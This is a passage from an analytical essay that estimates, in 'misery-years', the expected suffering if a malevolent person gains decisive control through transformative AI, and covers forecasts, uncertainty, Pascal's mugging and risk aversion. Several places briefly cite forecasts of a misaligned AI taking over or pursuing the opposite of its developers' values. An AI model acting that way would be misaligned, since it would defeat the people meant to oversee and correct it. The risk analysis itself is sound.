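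The remaining 26% covers more than takeover by a person or small group, since the single power could also be a misaligned AI or a world government that answered to voters. In Metaculus' *Will one government govern 80% of Earth's population and economy by 2100?*, 145 forecasters put the chance at 6%. That figure is not conditional on transformative AI arriving, and it excludes cases where a company or AI dominates the world while national governments continue to exist.

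How much the forecast of a multipolar world matters depends on the effects described above. Suppose that humans stay in charge, and that the expected malevolent share is 10% when a contest leaves one winner and 4% with several powers because neighbours remove one cruel ruler in five. The overall share is then 7% if the chance of a multipolar world is 50%, and about 5.6% if it is 74%. That change in the forecast lowers the estimate by only a fifth, whereas raising the probability of decisive control from 1% to 10%, the ends of its range, increases it tenfold.

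A higher chance of a multipolar world could also raise the estimate. If threats and wars caused enough suffering to make such a world as bad as one with a malevolent share of 12%, the overall figure would be 11% at a 50% chance of a multipolar world and about 11.5% at a 74% chance.

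## A worked estimate and how far to trust it

The published figures closest to an overall estimate are all probabilities, with no amount of suffering attached, so expected suffering has to be calculated from separate estimates. Althaus's "perhaps even more than 1%" covers only regimes that cause astronomical suffering. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, has informally put the chance of a "near miss" at 1 in 30,000, give or take a factor of ten. In a near miss, an error makes an AI pursue the exact opposite of the human values its developers had specified, which can happen without a malevolent person. The 0.3% from 80,000 Hours and Caplan's 5% are for lasting totalitarian rule, whether or not the ruler wants anyone to suffer.

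### Inputs and results

The unit in this calculation is the misery-year, which is one year spent by one mind in a state as bad as that of an inmate in a North Korean prison camp. All the probabilities are conditional on transformative AI arriving this century.

| Input | Low | Middle | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person or small group gains decisive control | 1% | 3% | 10% | Ends adapted from the published guesses of Clare and Davidson; middle illustrative |
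| The controller is malevolent or fanatical | 2% | 11% | 28% | Illustrative |
| The controller chooses lasting suffering | 1.5% | 6.5% | 19% | Figures for fanatics start from the survey on eternal punishment; the rest is illustrative |
| Minds that suffer | 80 million | 10 billion | 2 × 10¹⁷ | Illustrative, built on sourced populations |
| Years the suffering lasts | 100 | 1,000 | 1 million | Low figure based on history; the others illustrative |

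The low estimate of the number of minds is 1% of humanity. The middle estimate is 1% of a trillion digital minds, the population that the median participant in Caviola and Saad's survey expected ten years after the first digital mind. The high estimate is 1% of the digital minds that a millionth of the Sun's output could run if each needed as much power as a human brain.

For duration, the low figure follows 80,000 Hours, which notes that no oppressive regime has kept its form for more than a century or so. The Nazis ruled Germany for 12 years, and the Soviet Union lasted 69. The middle figure comes from Caplan's definition of lasting totalitarianism.

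| Result | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of deliberate, lasting suffering | 1 in 330,000 | 1 in 4,700 | 1 in 190 |
| Misery-years if it happens | 8 billion | 10 trillion | 2 × 10²³ |
| Expected misery-years | 24,000 | 2.1 billion | about 10²¹ |

In the low case, the expected suffering is equivalent to 300 people spending 80 years in the camps. The middle result is equivalent to North Korea's whole population of 26 million spending about 80 years there, and the high result to everyone now alive spending more than 100 billion years there. The high result is more than 10¹⁶ times the low one.

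These results cover only suffering that a controller chooses and makes last. In the middle case, malevolence and fanaticism make about an additional 4% of all controllers indifferent to suffering, while 0.7% are deliberately cruel. If an indifferent controller causes a tenth as much suffering as a cruel one, including this additional group raises the middle result by about 60%. If the two cause equal amounts, the result is almost seven times as large. Conflicts, copying errors and AI systems that extrapolate their owner's wishes would add more, but there is too little evidence to estimate how much.

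### Which inputs matter most

In the next table, each input moves from its low to its high value while the other four stay at their middle values.

| Input | Expected misery-years | High result divided by low result |
|---|---|---|
| Minds that suffer | 17 million to 4 × 10¹⁶ | 2.5 billion |
| Years the suffering lasts | 210 million to 2.1 trillion | 10,000 |
| The controller is malevolent or fanatical | 390 million to 5.5 billion | 14 |
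| The controller chooses lasting suffering | 500 million to 6.3 billion | 13 |
| Someone gains decisive control | 720 million to 7.2 billion | 10 |

The order of the last three inputs means little, because a slightly wider range for any of them would change it. The gap between them and the first two is real, because a probability of 3% can rise at most 33-fold before it reaches 100%, whereas the number of minds has no such limit.

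Digital minds account for most of the range in the first row. Someone certain that only biological creatures can suffer and that people will stay on one planet might put the high figure at ten billion. That would shrink the range from 2.5 billion-fold to 125-fold, and duration would then matter most.

A long estimate for the regime's duration is hard to reconcile with a high estimate of other risks. The philosopher David Thorstad, in a paper summarised by the newsletter Future Matters, points out that the greater the risk of catastrophe, the shorter the future humanity can expect. The same applies to a tyranny. A regime with a 1 in 10 chance of being destroyed each century would last about 1,000 years on average, and an average of a million years requires a risk of 1 in 10,000 per century. Thorstad adds that the tension disappears if the risk falls to almost nothing after the next few centuries.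 A ruler with advanced AI and no rivals might be able to reduce the risk to his regime that far.

The forecast of how many powers will exist changed the earlier estimate by only a fifth and matters less than any input in the table.

### Why the middle case is not the average

The middle case is a poor guide to expected suffering. Suppose that the low, middle and high values of each probability are equally likely. The three probabilities then average about 5%, 14% and 9%, and if they are independent, their product averages 1 in 1,700, almost three times the middle result. If they rise and fall together, the product averages 1 in 540. This might happen if, for example, the conditions that make it easy to seize power also favour ruthless people.

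Wider uncertainty makes the gap much larger. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve, so that it is as likely to be ten times above its median as ten times below it. Take four uncertain factors, each lognormal with a log standard deviation of 1.5, which means that nine times in ten the true value lies within a factor of 12 of the median. When independent factors multiply, the variances of their logarithms add:

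σ² = 4 × 1.5² = 9, so σ = 3.

The mean of a lognormal quantity is e^(σ²/2) times its median. Here that is e^4.5, or about 90. If the middle result of 2.1 billion misery-years were the median, the mean would be about 190 billion, and 93 cases in 100 would fall below it. The worst 1% of cases begin 2.33 standard deviations above the median, and their share of the total is

Φ(σ − 2.33) = Φ(0.67) ≈ 75%,

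where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x.

This is an approximation, because a lognormal distribution allows probabilities above 1. The curve for the second input, which has a median of 11%, puts a 7% chance on values above 100%. Capping all three probabilities at 1 lowers the ratio of mean to median from 90 to about 45 and makes the worst cases somewhat less dominant.

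The amount of suffering is far more uncertain than this example assumes. The high estimate is 25 trillion times the low one, and the average depends almost entirely on how much probability the estimator gives to the top of the range. Suppose lasting suffering comes to 10 trillion misery-years in nearly every case, but has a one-in-a-million chance of reaching 2 × 10²³. That chance multiplies the expected total by 20,000. No evidence could show whether the right probability is one in a thousand, one in a million or one in a billion.

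*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Future Fund, uses the difference between typical and average values to argue that the risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI is probably low. It draws on a survey that asked 42 people interested in AI risk about six steps adapted from Carlsmith's chain. The product of their average answers was 18.7%. A computer then picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the six answers, repeating this 5,000 times. About half of the results were below 3%, and about one in twenty were 50% or higher. The geometric mean, the average on a logarithmic scale, was 1.6%.

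The results cluster at the low end because the estimate multiplies six probabilities, and high ones cannot make up for a low one. If four steps are at 60% and one is at 10%, the product is about 1% even when the sixth is certain. The essay borrows its method from a 2018 paper by Sandberg, Drexler and Ord about why we see no alien civilisations, and repeats an illustration by the blogger Scott Alexander. If God flips a coin and makes 10 billion civilisations for heads and none for tails, the average is 5 billion, but finding none would not be surprising.

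Expected harm, however, should be estimated from the mean of the simulated risks, not from 1.6%. Because the computer draws each answer independently, that mean is still about 18.7%, and much of it comes from the few very dangerous worlds. The essay acknowledges that a pessimist could emphasize those worlds instead. The median is the better guide to what will probably happen, but decisions about how much to spend on prevention should use the mean.

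Two features of the simulation also affect how far its results apply elsewhere. It mixes answers from different people, which removes the tendency of people who are pessimistic about one step to be pessimistic about the others. Its result also depends on every step being necessary, as the essay says. Malevolent control could lead to catastrophe by several routes, and a low probability for one route does not lower the probability of the others. Among the 14 respondents who called themselves experts, fully or marginally, the skew was milder, and only 35% to 40% of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%.

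### False precision

The figure of 1 in 4,700 is a guess made by multiplying invented numbers, though its precision can make it look like a measurement. Varying the three probabilities within ranges that seem reasonable changes the answer by a factor of almost 1,800. Survey evidence for one factor also does not make up for the lack of any evidence for another.

Experienced forecasters disagree just as widely when an event has no precedent. *How likely are various precursors of existential risk* reports estimates from the forecasting group Samotsvety. For biological weapons, the range was only 2% to 2.5%. For the possibility that we live in a simulation and somebody shuts it down, it was 0.001% to 3%, and for an alien invasion the top of the range was 400,000 times the bottom. Malevolent control falls somewhere between these examples, because coups and atrocities have a long record but nobody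 has ever had the means to make suffering last for a thousand years.

The usual reply is that people who refuse to give a number still act on an implicit one. A government that spends nothing on this danger is acting as though the product were tiny, and nobody can check its reasoning. That is a good reason to write the numbers down, but not to report them to two significant figures. It would be more honest to report the middle result as "some thousands to one against", together with the range.

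The estimate may also be biased low. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, the forum version of Carlsmith's report, suspected that the report's estimate suffered from the "multiple-stage fallacy", a bias towards low products that Carlsmith himself had warned about. The commenter also complained that effective altruists habitually published figures for AI risk that were too low.

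The gap between the worked estimate and Althaus's guess could be a case of this. His "perhaps even more than 1%" is about 50 times the middle result and twice the high one. Definitions explain part of the gap, since his regime needs only a share of the universe and has no deadline. But he also judged the likelihood of the event as a whole rather than multiplying the probabilities of separate steps. Nobody knows yet which method is more accurate.

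### Small probabilities of enormous harm

In the thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and threatens to use magic powers to torture a vast number of people if you refuse. You think he is almost certainly lying. But he can always name a larger number, and if you decide by multiplying probabilities by amounts, you will hand over your wallet once the number is large enough. Most people conclude that something is wrong with the multiplication. An estimate dominated by a one-in-a-million chance of 2 × 10²³ misery-years looks uncomfortably similar.

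Fear may strengthen the resemblance. Brennan-Marquez, who thinks catastrophe from misaligned AI is unlikely, suggests that the idea of a "sadistic AGI" that enjoys human suffering is terrifying at any probability above zero, and that this helps explain why the concern attracts so much attention. The same could be true of a sadistic human with an obedient AI. Estimators who find the outcome unbearable to imagine may not notice that their conclusion no longer depends on its probability.

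Gregory Lewis replies to the general worry in his post *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian*. As Future Matters summarises it, society takes one-in-a-million risks seriously in aviation safety and asteroid defence, so a risk of that size is no reason to abandon expected value. By this standard the event itself is not Pascalian, because even the low result, 1 in 330,000, is above one in a million.

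If an estimator ignores every outcome rarer than one in a million, however, the middle case can include the extreme figure of 2 × 10²³ only if that amount has at least a 1 in 215 chance of occurring once a ruler has chosen lasting suffering. One problem with such a cutoff is that its effect depends on how finely the estimator divides outcomes. An outcome with a probability of 1 in 500,000 counts, but if the estimator divides it into ten equally likely, more detailed outcomes, each has a probability of 1 in 5 million and the estimator ignores all ten.

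Richard Yetter Chappell's answer to Lewis avoids this by considering how well the evidence supports a probability. He argues that a probability above one in a million is plausibly worth acting on, and that a smaller one can also matter if it rests on good evidence, such as the chance of casting the deciding vote in a very large election. The probabilities of astronomical suffering under a malevolent ruler rest on very little evidence, so the exception does not apply to them. An estimator who accepts Chappell's argument has good reason to act on the middle result and much less reason to act on the extreme tail.

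People deciding how to spend money or time need to estimate the chance that their own work prevents the outcome, which is much smaller than the chance of the outcome itself. A project that cut the middle probability by a thousandth would have a 1 in 4.7 million chance of preventing the outcome. Caplan made a similar calculation on Econlib about research into global catastrophes. He reckoned that a book chapter with a one-in-a-million chance of eliminating one such risk was worth $70,000, which implies that eliminating the risk would be worth $70 billion. He also remarked that no sensible person loses sleep over a one-in-a-million threat to their own life. This is consistent with his estimate, because reducing a risk too small for one person to worry about can be worth a great deal of money when billions of people share it.

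### Risk aversion, and suffering against happiness

People who reject plain expected value often describe themselves as risk-averse, but the term covers two attitudes that favor opposite choices here. Suppose one charity will certainly prevent 1,000 misery-years, and another has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing 2 billion. The second prevents 2,000 on average. A donor who wants to avoid achieving nothing will choose the first charity, while a donor who most wants to avoid the worst worlds will choose the second, and would do so even if its average were somewhat lower than the first's.

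The second attitude gives the tail more weight than expected value does. For someone who holds, for instance, that a catastrophe 100 times as large is 1,000 times as bad, the estimates in misery-years understate the case for prevention. A donor with the first attitude would heavily discount these estimates, along with nearly all work on rare disasters.

Views about happiness change how this danger compares with others, though not the number of misery-years. Future Matters reports that the Samotsvety forecasters put the chance of an existential catastrophe through misaligned AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, about 1,200 times the middle probability of deliberate, lasting suffering. If the takeover prevented a trillion happy minds from living for 1,000 years each, the expected loss would be 250 trillion happy years, compared with 2.1 billion misery-years from malevolent control.

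The takeover is the greater evil unless one misery-year outweighs about 117,000 happy years. At that ratio, one second in the camps cancels out about 32 hours of happiness, so preventing malevolent control comes first for anyone who would refuse that trade. Some people would refuse far better offers, such as ten years of bliss for one second of extreme suffering, a ratio of more than 300 million to one. Others would accept the second of suffering for a few minutes of happiness. People who think it is no loss when a happy life is never lived would put preventing malevolent control first at any ratio. Better forecasts would not settle these disagreements, because they are about values.

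### Whether publishing an estimate could do harm

Writing about how a ruler could make suffering last might give the idea to someone who would act on it. Extortionists could also learn from public attention to these risks which threats frighten people most. An estimate would do more harm than good if it persuaded a few officials to take precautions but also led one tyrant to inflict such suffering.

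The idea of eternal punishment is thousands of years old, however, and many participants in the survey agreed with building a hell when asked. A would-be tyrant could learn little of use from a probability. Practical details, such as how to make digital minds suffer using few resources or which threats have worked, are more dangerous, and an estimate can omit them. As a rough comparison, if publicity raised the chance that a dangerous ruler chooses lasting suffering from 6.5% to 7%, but also led to safeguards that lowered the chance of decisive control by a tenth, the expected suffering would fall by about 3%. Without the safeguards, it would rise by almost 8%.

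Clare's estimate for 80,000 Hours is low partly because he expects the rest of the world to resist. If readers take the low number as a reason to relax, that resistance may not happen. An estimator can avoid this problem by giving two figures, one for a world that works to prevent the danger and one for a world that does not.

Broad campaigns may also have unintended effects. DiGiovanni's guide suggests that targeted work on s-risks may be better than broad efforts because it influences fewer features of the future and so has fewer ways to backfire. By that reasoning, a briefing for people who design safeguards at AI companies is safer than a public campaign about digital hells.

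### What a rough estimate can do

The size of the total is the least reliable part of the estimate, but comparisons often do not need it. Suppose a government must choose between rules that halve the chance that anyone gains decisive control and better screening for dark traits. The screening lowers a malevolent person's chance of reaching power from five times an ordinary contender's to twice. The rules cut the expected suffering by half. Screening cuts the probability of deliberate, lasting suffering by only about 38%, because it leaves the share of fanatical winners unchanged, and fanatics are more likely to want suffering to last. The number of minds and the number of years, by far the most uncertain inputs, are the same under both measures and cancel out.

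If fanatics also cause most of the suffering, because their wishes grow with their resources and a sadist's do not, screening does even worse than 38%. Screening could instead beat the rules if the test also caught the narcissists who tend to lead fanatical movements. The estimate cannot establish which assumption is right, but it shows that the government's choice depends on who leads fanatical movements and not on how many digital minds there will be.

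Caplan used his own guesses in this way. In a passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, he puts the risk of lasting world totalitarianism at 3% if genetic tests for personality become cheap and accurate and parents remain free to use them as they wish, and at 10% if governments extensively regulate the technology. Someone who thinks both figures are ten times too high can still agree that regulation would roughly triple the risk. Caplan offers no measurements to support the tripling either, but it is a narrower claim, and a critic can dispute it without first settling the chance of world totalitarianism.

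Absolute figures are harder to use, because a decision about money can depend on which case is right. According to 80,000 Hours, the world spends between $10 million and $100 million a year on problems related to stable totalitarianism. Suppose that ten years of spending at the upper figure, or $1 billion, lowered the probability of deliberate, lasting suffering by 1%. Preventing one misery-year would then cost about $47 in the middle case, which is extremely cheap, and about $4 million in the low case. Comparing the measures with each other avoids this difficulty, as long as they change only the probability of the suffering and not its amount. A law that protected digital minds from abuse would change the amount, so comparing it with the other two measures requires at least a rough estimate of how many such minds there will be.
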